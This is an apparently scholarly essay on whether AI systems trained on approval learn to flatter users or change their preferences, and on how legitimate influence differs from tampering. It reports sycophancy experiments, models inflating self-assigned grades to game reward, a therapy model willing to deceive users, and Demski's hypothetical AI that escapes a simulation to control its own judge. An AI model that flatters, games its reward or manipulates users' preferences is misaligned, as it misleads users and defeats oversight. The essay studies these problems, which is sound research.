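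The tests before release had looked good. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company overruled them because of the users' response. That trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, so it shared a weakness with the training signal. If people press thumbs-up for flattery, a model that flatters them will do well both in training and in a trial that counts thumbs-ups.

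OpenAI's accounts show that users rated the model well, but not whether anyone came to believe something false or to want something new. It is quite possible that many people already liked agreement, and that training adapted the model to this preference. The incident therefore supports the claim that training on approval can reward flattery in a real product. Experiments are needed to test whether flattery then changes the people who receive it.

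### What flattery does to its audience

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often models take the user's side. They gave 11 models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case. On average, the models found the writer not at fault in 51% of the posts.

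Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on the effect of sycophantic replies. In the first, 804 people read about an invented quarrel and a reply that either supported the person asking or sided with the forum's verdict. In the second, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. People who got the sycophantic replies judged themselves to be more in the right, by about two points on a seven-point scale for the invented quarrels and one point for the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 0.49 points respectively. They still rated the replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* reports three experiments with 2,405 participants and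 reaches the same conclusion.

The direct effect is that people who have done something wrong come to believe they were right. That belief may be why they become less willing to apologize, since few people apologize for something they think was justified. They could also care less about the other person, but ratings taken right after one conversation can't distinguish between these explanations.

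The experiment with invented quarrels also can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism, because one group read that the person was right and the other read that the person was wrong. In a later study that included a neutral chatbot, users of a flattering chatbot were more certain of their views than users of one that challenged them, but no more certain than users of the neutral one. Certainty isn't the same as feeling in the right, but the result suggests that criticism could have caused some of the gap between the groups in the earlier experiment.

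People don't seem to be good at noticing how an agreeable chatbot affects their thinking. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on technical problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. Most of them didn't notice that sycophancy affected the answers. One participant thought he had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because his own questions were uninformed. Another rated the less sycophantic chatbot as unreliable because it had disputed his mistaken theory, which he still believed. A reader who had fallen for the claim about experts might likewise rate the briefing assistant lower for an honest correction. But participants felt that they improved more with the less sycophantic chatbot and found working with it more engaging.

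Real conversations show a similar link between approval and loss of judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might undermine users' ability to see and decide things for themselves. In some, Claude endorsed a user's belief that he was being persecuted or was extraordinarily important. In others, it passed firm moral judgement on people it knew only from the user's account, or wrote intimate messages that users apparently sent word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but the rate was higher on subjects such as relationships. Conversations with the potential for this kind of harm became more common over time.

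Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential, so a developer who trained on those ratings would reward such conversations. However, Sharma and colleagues measured potential rather than actual harm, and they observed conversations without assigning users to different chatbots. People who come to a chatbot looking for confirmation may be both more likely to get it and more likely to press thumbs-up when they do. A chatbot that endorses a user's story of persecution acts on her beliefs, and one that writes a message for her may take the place of her own decision about what to say, but neither is evidence that her preferences have changed.

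### Three weeks with a flatterer

To find a change in preferences, researchers have to follow people for longer than one conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 participants, who were randomly assigned to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. The neutral chatbot presented several perspectives without taking sides, which makes it a better baseline than the challenging one for isolating the effect of active agreement.

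People usually prefer advice from friends and family to advice from a chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the flattered group than in the neutral group. The difference appeared early and lasted throughout the three weeks. The flattered participants were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with them. When another 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

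This comes closer than anything else in these studies to a lasting change in what people want, but the effects are small and may have another explanation. Participants may have preferred the chatbot because they came to think it understood them and gave useful advice. If so, the change is mainly in belief, and it would shrink once they learned that the chatbot's makers had instructed it to agree with them. Researchers could test this by telling participants about the instruction and then asking them again whose advice they want. A shift that survived this test and lasted for months would be much stronger evidence of a preference change in the strict sense.

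The experiment also had no way to reward the chatbot for the small shift in participants. Ibrahim and colleagues gave the chatbot fixed instructions, cleared its memory after each conversation and did not train it on the participants' reactions, so it did not learn to cause the shift.

None of these studies shows a system learning to alter real people's lasting preferences for the sake of reward. Williams and colleagues trained on users' reactions, but the users were simulated and each lasted only a turn or two. The Cheng and Ibrahim teams measured real people but did not train on their reactions. OpenAI trained on real users' feedback, but it reported only what users liked and did not measure whether their tastes had changed. To close the gap, an experiment would have to train a model on the same people's feedback over weeks or months and compare their informed preferences with those of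 a control group. It would be expensive, and a positive result would mean that the training had altered participants' lasting preferences, which is the effect that makes the question worrying.

### Models that grade themselves

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) describes a cleaner experiment on sensor tampering. Two small language models produced answers and then graded each one from 0 to 1. In one condition, this grade was the model's reward. In a second, the model still graded itself, but an external score determined the reward. In a third, the model gave no grade and received only the external score. The models classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic and summarized news articles in one sentence.

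The theory behind the experiment is a simpler relative of the delusion-box argument. Suppose honest work yields an expected reward of at most $r$ per step, with $r$ below 1, while a perfect grade always yields 1. Let $\gamma$ be the weight of a reward that arrives one step later, compared with the same reward now. An agent that always awards itself a perfect grade receives $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$ in total. An agent that works honestly for one step, and gets the most possible from then on, receives at most $r + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least

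$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r,$$

which is always positive. Cheating therefore beats honest work however little the agent cares about the future.

The models behaved much as the argument predicts. On summaries, a model that set its own reward soon reached a reward of about 0.95, although its external quality score (the overlap in wording with a reference summary) was about 0.05. Models with an external reward reached about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average external score. On summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it didn't. The difference, about 0.37, can be attributed to control over the reward. The other 0.55 was present without that control, since the models overrated their summaries even when they had nothing to gain.

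Inflation was much lower on tasks with clear answers. It was about 0.20 for film reviews when the grade set the reward, and close to zero or negative for reviews and arithmetic when it didn't. One model kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades, so learning to cheat did not always stop a model from doing the task. The low quality of the self-graded summaries is also less dramatic than it looks. Where the grade alone determined the reward, training did not directly reward better summaries, so their quality may have drifted.

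The affected link is the report, which the model typed itself, with no camera, log or person in between. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether training will reward an easy shortcut, but a poor guide to how hard it would be to influence a human judge. Africa and Ting also tested only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

The design is still worth copying. It compares grades that count with grades that don't, which separates the effect of reward from what the model would do anyway. Research on flattery needs the same separation, because models learn from human writing before any approval training, and that writing contains plenty of flattery. Williams and colleagues note that it remains unclear how much of a typical model's sycophancy comes from training on approval. Their simulated users allow a similar comparison, since the model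 could gain by giving bad advice to some users and not to others, but most studies of real users lack one.

### Is reward what a trained model wants?

This leaves open whether any model pursues influence as a means to reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks much of the theory of wireheading goes wrong here, because reward shapes a model during training but nothing guarantees that the model will come to want it. A high reward strengthens whatever inside the model led to the rewarded action. If that action was flattery, the model may develop a habit of flattering or something like a concern to please the user, neither of which requires it to know that a score exists.

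Turner therefore objects to both the easy and the hard problem of wireheading as Demski describes them. He would rather ask which sequence of rewards will give a model good values of its own than try to build a model that maximizes human judgement without corrupting that judgement. He is confident that skilful training on human feedback can give a model such values.

Demski agrees that training an agent by reinforcement learning does not by definition make it seek reward. His concern, as with the bridge labels, is which models feedback can rule out. While the reader judges well, a model that produces whatever the scoring process will score highly does as well as one that serves her, and it does better once she judges badly. Feedback cannot penalize the model for tracking the scoring process, because that process produces the feedback.

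Turner replies that it matters when an AI learns about its training. An AI might already care about diamonds by then, and that concern might already produce the behaviour that earns reward. Training would have little left to correct, so a separate drive to seek reward might never grow. In an extreme case, the AI could stop its own learning, so later feedback could not change its values. Turner also argues that training strengthens motives that help to bring about rewarded actions, rather than those that best predict the reward.

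Demski doubts, with low confidence, that the order in which a model learns things matters so much. He thinks some theoretical work on large neural networks suggests that training behaves almost as if every hypothesis were available from the start, in which case early lessons would not prevent later ones. He finds this more plausible for language models than for other kinds of reinforcement learning. He also sees the appeal of locking in good values early, before a model is sophisticated enough to reason about its training, but has trouble imagining powerful methods for doing so.

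The two positions are partly compatible. Demski shows that feedback can't eliminate a model that tracks the scoring process, and Turner gives reasons why training might never produce one. Their disagreement matters much more in new situations than in familiar ones, where training will strengthen a habit of flattery whether or not the model cares about its score. In a new situation, a model with that habit will probably keep doing what worked before, but a model that seeks high scores would look for other ways to get them, including slowly changing its user's tastes, even if nobody had ever rewarded it for doing so.

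The limited evidence on motives comes mostly from the simulated-user study. Williams and colleagues let a trained therapy model reason privately before replying. Its reasoning almost always defended the harmful advice as good for the user and seldom showed openly harmful motives, though quite often it was willing to deceive users, supposedly for their own benefit. At face value, this fits Turner's account better than a plan to collect ratings. But Williams and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answers, and they had not trained the model with such reasoning. The grade inflation in the self-grading experiment doesn't settle the matter either. Training made high grades more likely because they earned more reward, and a simple habit of writing high numbers would be enough to explain the result. Africa and Ting do expect that more capable models,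 aware of their situation, might inflate their grades for indirect benefits such as more trust or wider use, even when the grades don't affect reward.

Demski also gives a practical reason to work out the theory before relying on well-chosen rewards. Suppose trainers repeatedly give a model the chance to interfere with its reward circuitry, penalizing it when it does and rewarding it when it doesn't. The model might learn to avoid improper influence on its reward in general, or only to keep away from circuits. The examples are consistent with both, and the trainers never penalized the model for manipulating the person who gives the reward.

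## Why a changed preference is not simply a false reading

A thermometer with a match held under it may show 40 degrees in a room that is at 18. The reading is false because the room has its own temperature, whatever the instrument shows. When the briefing assistant lies to its reader about experts, her rating can be checked against a similar fact, since she would rate the filler 2 if she knew the truth. Once she has acquired a taste for filler, it is much harder to say what is wrong with her 9. She knows what she is reading, she likes it, and the log records her score correctly.

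A person's preferences, unlike a thermometer's readings, have normative authority, which means that they help to settle what counts as serving her well. If two soups are equally nourishing, a cook serves a client better by making her favourite than by making the one she dislikes, mainly because she likes it. Giving her a taste for a soup may therefore make it a better soup to serve her, whereas heating a thermometer doesn't make the room any warmer.

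In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the nine days of filler earned 81 points of observed reward and 18 of intended reward, because the correct settings, $\Theta_*$, stayed fixed. But if her tastes help to determine the intended reward, $\Theta_*$ may have changed with them. If it now fully matches her new tastes, the intended total is also 81, and comparing the implemented reward with the intended one no longer identifies tampering, because the assistant has changed both.

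We can't plausibly treat $\Theta_*$ as fixed, because then every lasting change of taste would count as corruption, even that of a woman who took up poetry and came to love it. Nor can we plausibly say that it changes whenever a person's preferences do, because then nothing an assistant did to its client's preferences would count as corruption, and the ideal assistant would teach people to love whatever is easiest to supply.

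### Instruments and standards

The argument doesn't apply to every human judge. Wen and colleagues hired students to decide whether programs were correct. If a model had given those students a lasting fondness for tangled code, they might have approved more faulty programs, but the programs would still have failed, so changing the students would have been ordinary sensor tampering. A person's preferences help determine what counts as success only where the task is at least partly to give her what she wants, and even then they don't settle every question. For example, a patient's wishes help determine which treatment is best for her, but not whether it shrinks the tumour.

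Even if a changed preference is not a false reading, changing it could still be tampering. From 1889 to 1960, a bar of platinum and iridium kept near Paris defined the length of the metre. If a vandal had secretly stretched it, measurements against the bar would still have been correct by the definition at the time, although every table in the world would have measured slightly less. People would rightly have called this sabotage, because they relied on the bar and the vandal had no right to alter it.

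Someone whose preferences help define success is more like that bar than like a thermometer. The main difference between her and the bar is that she may change her own mind whenever she likes. The reader's score is therefore not false, so any complaint about her new taste has to concern who changed it, how, or into what.

### A family of reward functions

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the problem using a family of reward functions, $R_\theta$. Here $\theta$ is the person's state of mind, which the AI system's actions can change, and $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ is how she would rate, in that state of mind, an action $a$ that takes the world from $s$ to $s'$. The paper gives no member of the family priority, whereas Everitt and colleagues gave one setting of the rule, $\Theta_*$, a special status.

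Each $\theta$ can rate an entire course of events, including the days on which the person is in some other state of mind. For a horizon of $H$ steps, a policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if it maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every $\theta$ that the person could reach. A change in the person's scores doesn't by itself make a situation ambiguous. If the reader came to rate reports 9 instead of 6 and her other scores stayed the same, ten days of reports would be optimal under both her old and new tastes.

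In the main example in Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories each day, which makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state.

| | Do nothing | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob under the influence | −100 | 100 |

In his natural state, Bob doesn't want the system to show him conspiracy-theory material, even if he already is a conspiracy theorist. In his influenced state, he wants the system to show it to him even if he has stopped believing. Over ten days, doing nothing is worth 100 to natural Bob and −1,000 to influenced Bob. Showing him the material every day is worth −1,000 to natural Bob and 1,000 to influenced Bob, and no policy is best for both.

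Suppose the system scores each day by Bob's state of mind on that day. Doing nothing scores 10 a day. Influencing him scores −100 on the first day and 100 on each day after that. Over two days, doing nothing has the higher total, 20 to 0. Over three days, influencing him has the higher total, 100 to 30.

The example of Bob makes it too easy to side with natural Bob, as most people will, because conspiracy theories are mostly false. Bob's new enthusiasm for them probably rests on false beliefs and might not survive the truth, in which case it would not be a preference change in the strict sense. Carroll and colleagues define $\theta$ broadly enough to include beliefs and emotions, because existing methods of learning a reward function from human feedback don't separate them from preferences, though they agree that it seems strange to count a change of belief as a change in the reward function.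 Bob's case shows how the definition works, but a better test of authority needs someone who is fully informed both before and after the change.

### Poetry in place of filler

The reader meets that condition because she knows what filler is and likes it anyway. Suppose her new taste raises her score for filler to 9 and leaves her other scores unchanged.

| Plan for ten days | Total by her old taste | Total by her new taste |
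|---|---|---|
| Ten reports | 60 | 60 |
| One day spent changing her taste, then nine days of filler | 18 | 81 |

The reports are better by her old taste, and the detour is better by her new one. By the new taste, the best plan would be ten days of filler, for 90. The situation is normatively ambiguous, and this time we can't resolve it by pointing to a false belief.

The same example works with poetry in place of the filler. The assistant spends the first day on a dull introduction to metre and rhyme, which she rates 0. From then on, it sends her a poem every morning instead of the news. She would once have rated the poems 2, but she now hears things in them that she used to miss, and she rates each one 9. Every number in the table stays the same, and if $\Theta_*$ is still her old taste, so does the gap between observed and intended reward. Yet many people who disliked the first story will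 be pleased for her, although a reader who needs the news for her job might disagree.

The two stories differ in what she came to like and how. We can separate these by imagining that the assistant produced her love of poetry overnight with an electrode, or that it patiently explained the craft of rewriting headlines until she found filler fascinating. The electrode makes the love of poetry look much worse, and the honest lessons make the taste for filler look at least a little better, even though the scores are identical in all four versions.

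Carroll and colleagues make the same point by pairing Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can urge her to work out. She doesn't want it to, but once she has exercised and has more energy, she wants it to urge her even when she is tired. Her table is the same as Bob's, with tired Diana in place of natural Bob. If the right answer is to side with natural Bob but with energetic Diana, no rule based only on the structure and the numbers can get both cases right.

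One could reply that the description is incomplete, and that a model containing every relevant fact would distinguish Bob from Diana and filler from poetry. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on what the model leaves out, but answer that designers will find it very hard to include everything relevant, especially as rewards. Even if designers succeed, someone still has to judge which facts matter. To add a note that the reader's taste came from an electrode, and to make that note affect the reward, someone must already have decided that electrodes matter.

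The designer still has to make the judgement even if she treats the person's taste as one more fact about the world, like the weather. A single reward rule could take both the briefing and the person's taste as inputs, but the designer would have to decide whether to score Tuesday's poem by Tuesday's taste, Monday's taste or some mixture. The obvious choice is to use each day's taste for that day, but it also favours influencing Bob once the horizon reaches three days.

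### Her preferences now

Standard decision theory doesn't settle whose preferences count. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that expected utility theory, the usual account of rational choice, explains how to act on preferences but not which preferences are acceptable.

A natural answer is that the person's present preferences have authority. When a client asks a meal planner for less salt, nobody has a better claim to speak for her. Her wish is also about the food rather than her own contentment, so a planner that removes the wish hasn't granted it, just as a borrower doesn't repay a loan by making the lender forget it. This view still allows preferences to change, because people can want to change them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention people who practise an art form so that they can appreciate it better. Similarly, an assistant gives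 a reader what she presently wants when she asks for a course in poetry and it teaches her to enjoy poetry, but not when it gives her a taste for filler she never asked for.

The difficulty is that present preferences change. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Each instruction expressed her preference at the time. If the latest preference always has authority, the reader's taste for filler has full authority from day two. By that standard, the assistant did wrong when it gave her the taste on day one, but it serves her perfectly for the other nine days.

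An assistant could instead stick to the preferences the reader had when it started. That would protect her from the taste for filler, but over a long enough period it would also hold her to tastes she has outgrown for good reasons of her own. It would rule out the unrequested poems as well. Many people love something that a friend or teacher introduced them to despite their lack of interest, and it is hard to believe that their earlier indifference should be decisive.

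### What she would want if she knew more

Perhaps the preferences that have authority are those a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts and had thought carefully about them. These idealised preferences explain why the lie about experts was wrong, since a reader who knew the truth would have rejected the filler. They also restore the comparison with a thermometer, because what a person says she wants becomes a possibly faulty reading of what she would want under better conditions. If there is a definite answer to what she would want under those conditions, changing her actual preferences does not change that answer, just as heating a thermometer does not warm the room.

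Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a version for humanity as a whole, called coherent extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could find out what such idealised people would want. No real person can give feedback from a position of complete knowledge, and correcting ordinary feedback for human error requires a reliable account of the errors, which behaviour alone doesn't provide. This is a serious practical problem, but idealised preferences could still have authority even if nobody could find out what they are.

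A deeper objection is that information need not undo a change of taste. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution, suited to people who are learning what they want or correcting a mistake. But they argue that when values change through drift, deliberate choice or a transforming experience, the later preferences are no more informed or rational than the earlier ones. Even if we told the reader everything, she would want reports before the change and filler after it. Her idealised preferences would still differ between the two times, and we couldn't decide which to follow by giving her more information.

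Kumar and colleagues' definition of corruption avoids a tie between the woman's earlier and later preferences by idealising those she had before any manipulation. This gives her earlier preferences priority, but only if someone has already established that the change came from manipulation and not, say, an education in poetry.

Even for one person at one time, full information may not lead to a single answer. Demski, developing an example of John Wentworth's, imagines someone whose whole morality is about keeping her ancestors' ghosts happy, which is why she is honest and works hard. If she learned that there were no ghosts, she would eventually find something else to live by, but she doesn't now trust that she would react well. Telling her the facts wouldn't settle how she ought to revise her values, and she may want help with that more than a prediction of what she would do.

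Demski also describes an agent that corrupts the idealised deliberation itself. Suppose an AI wants to do whatever an imaginary human society, deliberating under ideal conditions, would decide is best. It can't fully simulate such a society, so it reasons about what the society would decide. Suppose the society's members realize that they are in a thought experiment and that their decisions will guide the real world. To decide well, they simulate the real world, including an exact copy of the AI. Suppose also that the copy can break out of the simulation and control the deliberation.

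The AI's exact copy will make the same decision as the AI, so the AI can choose to have the society adopt the values that are easiest to satisfy, much as a simpler agent would rewrite its reward rule. This interferes with the AI's judge, even though that judge exists only in the AI's reasoning.

Demski doesn't offer this strange story as a forecast. One could rule it out by assuming that the imaginary people never build the simulation, but he would prefer an AI whose safety doesn't depend on assumptions about what people do. The problem also arises in a more ordinary form, without a simulation. Any real attempt to discover the reader's considered preferences has to give her information in some order and leave some of it out. An assistant that chooses what she reads while she makes up her mind can influence what she ends up preferring without telling her anything false. Appealing to her idealised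 preferences therefore restores the comparison with a sensor only if the agent can't influence the idealising process.

### Reasons beneath preferences

A preference only ranks two options, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest looking at the reasons people usually have for their rankings. People judge options by values such as health, beauty or honesty, weigh these judgements against each other where they can, and then choose. On this view, an assistant that works with someone over a long period should serve the values that produce her preferences.

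This helps explain why the filler and the poetry feel different. Perhaps the reader rated reports above filler because she valued understanding the world. If she comes to like filler, she may still hold that value, and it would still count against her score of 9 because filler doesn't serve it. The poems may not serve it either, but they could satisfy another value she already had, such as a love of beautiful things. Her reasons also help the assistant judge cases she has never scored, where knowing only that she ranked reports above filler would be little use.

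Values don't always determine a preference, however. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may value both freedom and security and have no settled view of how to weigh them. If an assistant talks her into moving, it hasn't falsified or replaced her preference, because she didn't yet have one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about AI systems that steer people in this way towards careers that designers have programmed the systems to treat as best. Neither a thermometer nor a metre bar is much of a parallel for influence that creates a preference where there was none.

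The deeper layers are not fixed either. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values, and review evidence that all four change. Abstract values differ between generations, apparently in response to conditions early in life, and a person's priorities shift with age. Values may be a steadier target than tastes, but an agent with a long enough horizon could try to change them too, which would raise the question of authority again at that deeper layer.

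Kanwal and Tran also question whether a preference always exists before someone asks about it. They cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when told the chance of survival rather than the equivalent chance of death. Answers also vary with whether people choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. If asking helps to create the preference, even the reader's original scores of 6 and 2 depended partly on the assistant's request for a score out of 10. But this may matter much less for strong preferences. Kanwal and Tran report that people come to like what they have chosen mainly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain, and a questionnaire is unlikely to have created a parent's wish for her child to be safe.

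### One person, several standards

These difficulties may arise simply because a person who changes has no single standard. Carroll and colleagues think this quite possible, and cite the philosophers Derek Parfit and Richard Pettigrew, among others, in support. They adapt an example of Parfit's about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, and an AI assistant could motivate him to start. But if he becomes a poet, he will come to hate the life and wish the assistant hadn't motivated him. If the assistant leaves him alone, he will never do what he most wants to do. He isn't necessarily misinformed before or after the change, so it isn't clear that a third, truer set of preferences would settle the matter.

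One response is to treat a life as a series of selves and give each some weight. Suppose the reader's new taste gets a weight of $w$ and her old taste gets $1-w$. Ten days of reports are worth 60 by both, while the detour is worth $18(1-w)+81w$, so the detour wins if

$$18 + 63w > 60, \quad\text{or}\quad w > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The calculation is easy, but it doesn't supply the weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Pettigrew and the philosopher L. A. Paul on the difficulty of weighing past, present and future selves. The difficulty is worse when an assistant can decide which selves will exist. The woman who loves filler exists only because the assistant created her. If her opinion counts in favour of the plan that produced her, an assistant could gain support for a plan by creating someone who approves of it.

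The weights also make sense only if a 9 from the new reader means the same as a 9 from the old one. Carroll and colleagues raise this problem in reply to a critic who insists that if Bob's numbers are right, the system should turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The critic has to assume that scores from different selves are comparable and that adding them up measures how well things went. Having natural Bob report a loss big enough to outweigh all the later gains wouldn't solve the problem, because influenced Bob could then report larger gains, and natural Bob could raise his figure again, with no obvious place to stop.

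Even if there were no single standard, some plans could still be ruled out. Ten days of dull introductions to metre would score 0 by both of the reader's tastes, so that plan would be a bad one by either standard. Carroll and colleagues observe that people help friends and relatives through great changes in acceptable ways without a theory of which self should count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that dividing a person's life into a series of selves ignores the practical unity that makes her one person. The reader makes plans that her later self has to carry out, and she has to live with what her earlier self decided.

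This is a good reason not to treat her earlier and later tastes as the opinions of two strangers. It suggests that how her taste changed matters, as well as how highly she would rate the result by each taste, though it doesn't show how much weight each taste should get.

### The wrong done to the person

A person also differs from a sensor in that she can be wronged. Tampering with a thermometer may wrong the people who rely on it, but not the thermometer itself. When an assistant alters its reader, the person who supplies the scores can herself object to what it did.

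Suppose the assistant gives the reader the taste for filler overnight, without her consent. Every later score is a 9, and she would refuse an offer to change her back. The assistant may still have wronged her. A surgeon who operates on a patient without permission has wronged him even if the operation goes well, and the reader's later approval is a weaker defence than the patient's would be, because the alteration itself produced it. Even if the taste had worn off by morning and her scores had not changed, she could still reasonably object on learning what had happened.

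The argument from consent often only repeats the case for present preferences, since she presumably didn't want the assistant to alter her. But someone who has never considered the possibility has no such preference to frustrate, and it still seems that the assistant should have asked. Consent therefore appears to matter partly because it is her mind, whatever she thinks about having it changed.

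A more serious difficulty is that people change each other's preferences all the time without asking. A friend's enthusiasm for jazz can lead us to like it too, and a novel can change the tastes of a reader who never asked for that. If every unrequested change of taste were a wrong, friends would wrong each other all the time. Diana's trainer is an intermediate case. It only urges her to exercise, and she is glad afterwards, but Carroll and colleagues point out that this may be paternalistic, since she may have every right to be left alone when she is tired and wants to be. Whether an influence wrongs someone therefore depends on more than whether she requested it, and the method surely matters.

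This sort of wrong is hard to express as a reward. In the model of Carroll and colleagues, a reward function scores what happens in the world and what the system does, but it doesn't directly score a change from one reward function to another. They suggest that allowing it to do so might better capture personal autonomy and the legitimacy of influence. Even then, a large enough gain could outweigh the penalty for the wrong. Over $n$ days, the briefing assistant's detour beats honest reports by $3n-9$ points. With a 100-point penalty for altering the reader, the detour would score lower than honest reports at any horizon up to 36 days, but higher from 37 days on. People who think the assistant has no right to alter her presumably don't think that depends on the number of days.

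## How to tell tampering from legitimate influence

The maker of a kitchen thermometer tests it at known temperatures and states the range in which it is reliable. Putting it in a furnace takes it outside that range. Everitt and colleagues similarly define tampering as making certain conditions fail, but no one has specified those conditions for a person.

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems must not change people's values illegitimately or prevent legitimate changes. The second duty has no counterpart for a thermometer, which can be sealed in a case to protect it. Protecting a person the same way, by cutting off every influence, would stop them from learning anything.

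Ammann judges the legitimacy of a value change by how it came about, not by whether the new value is good. She compares people who come to love jazz. One man suspects he is missing something and keeps going to concerts until he learns to appreciate the music. A woman joins a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love jazz. Both end up with the same taste, but most people would object only to what the cult did.

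### Four cases and seven tests

A gambler asks a therapist to help him lose his craving for betting, and after some months he no longer feels it. A school makes a girl take music lessons, which bore her at first, but by eighteen she loves string quartets and finds the songs she used to like rather thin.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) uses an imagined addiction to argue against the view that a life goes better the more desires it satisfies. Somebody injects you with a drug, and from then on you wake every morning with a strong desire for another dose. The doses are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The desire becomes painful only if you have to wait, and you never do, because the same person gives you a free supply for life. Hardly anyone would want this, even though over forty years the drug would create about 14,600 strong desires and satisfy every one.

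The remaining case is that of a real patient, a 48-year-old woman described in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986). Doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. It also gave her erotic sensations, and she began to stimulate herself compulsively. According to a passage in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at worst she used the device all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed an ulcer on the fingertip that turned the dial. She often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged for someone to limit her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back.

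A good test should count the therapy and the music lessons as legitimate influence and the drug as tampering. It should also count the stimulator as tampering, at least if an AI system gave it to its users to raise their scores. The table applies seven tests to the four cases.

| Test | Requested therapy | Music lessons | Parfit's drug | Brain stimulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creates no false beliefs | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
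| Works through reasons the person can assess | Mostly | Partly | Fail | Fail |
| Consent beforehand | Pass | Fail | Fail | Consent to pain treatment only |
| Endorsement afterwards | Probably | Probably | Wants each dose, but probably not the addiction | Sometimes |
| The person can stop or undo it | Pass | Can give up music, but not unlearn it | Fail | In principle, but she couldn't leave it alone |
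| The influence is open | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Nobody aims to make the person easier to satisfy | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

### Truth and reasons

None of the four cases depends on a false belief, so a ban on false beliefs wouldn't stop the drug or the stimulator. The ban is still useful against the briefing assistant's lie about experts, but it has to cover more than false statements, because true statements can also mislead. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes.

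Kanwal and Tran therefore apply the test to what the person ends up believing. If $b_t$ is a belief at time $t$ that affects what she wants, and $\mathcal{E}(b_t)$ is its error, the system must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1})]\le \mathcal{E}(b_t).$$

The expected error must not increase from one step to the next. This requirement rules out the talk of crashes if that talk makes the traveller overestimate the danger. Taken literally, the requirement might also rule out a chemistry teacher starting with a simplified model of the atom that she plans to correct a year later.

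The test of reasons does best on the four cases. The gambler and his therapist discuss why he bets, and he can reject what the therapist says, whereas the drug gives its victim nothing to consider. But much of a musical education doesn't work by argument. The girl hears the same pieces again and again until she notices more in them, and she picks up some of her teacher's enthusiasm. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking may contain no new information and yet not be clearly manipulative.

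A strict version of the test would rule out the pictures and much of the teaching. Asking only whether the person could give reasons for her new taste would allow far too much, because people easily find reasons for what they already like. A reasonable middle position is to require that the influence draw her attention to something she can examine for herself, such as how the four instruments in a quartet answer one another, and the drug and the electric current don't do this.

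### Consent and the ability to stop

Consent works well as a test for the therapy, and Carroll and colleagues note that someone could meaningfully ask a recommender system to influence her to learn more mathematics. But the girl never agreed to her music lessons, and could hardly have known what she was agreeing to if she had. The patient agreed to pain treatment but not to a compulsion. Someone therefore has to decide how closely what a person agrees to must match the result. If "improve my life" is enough, an assistant may do almost anything, but if the person must foresee her new taste in detail, she can't consent to acquiring one she doesn't yet understand.

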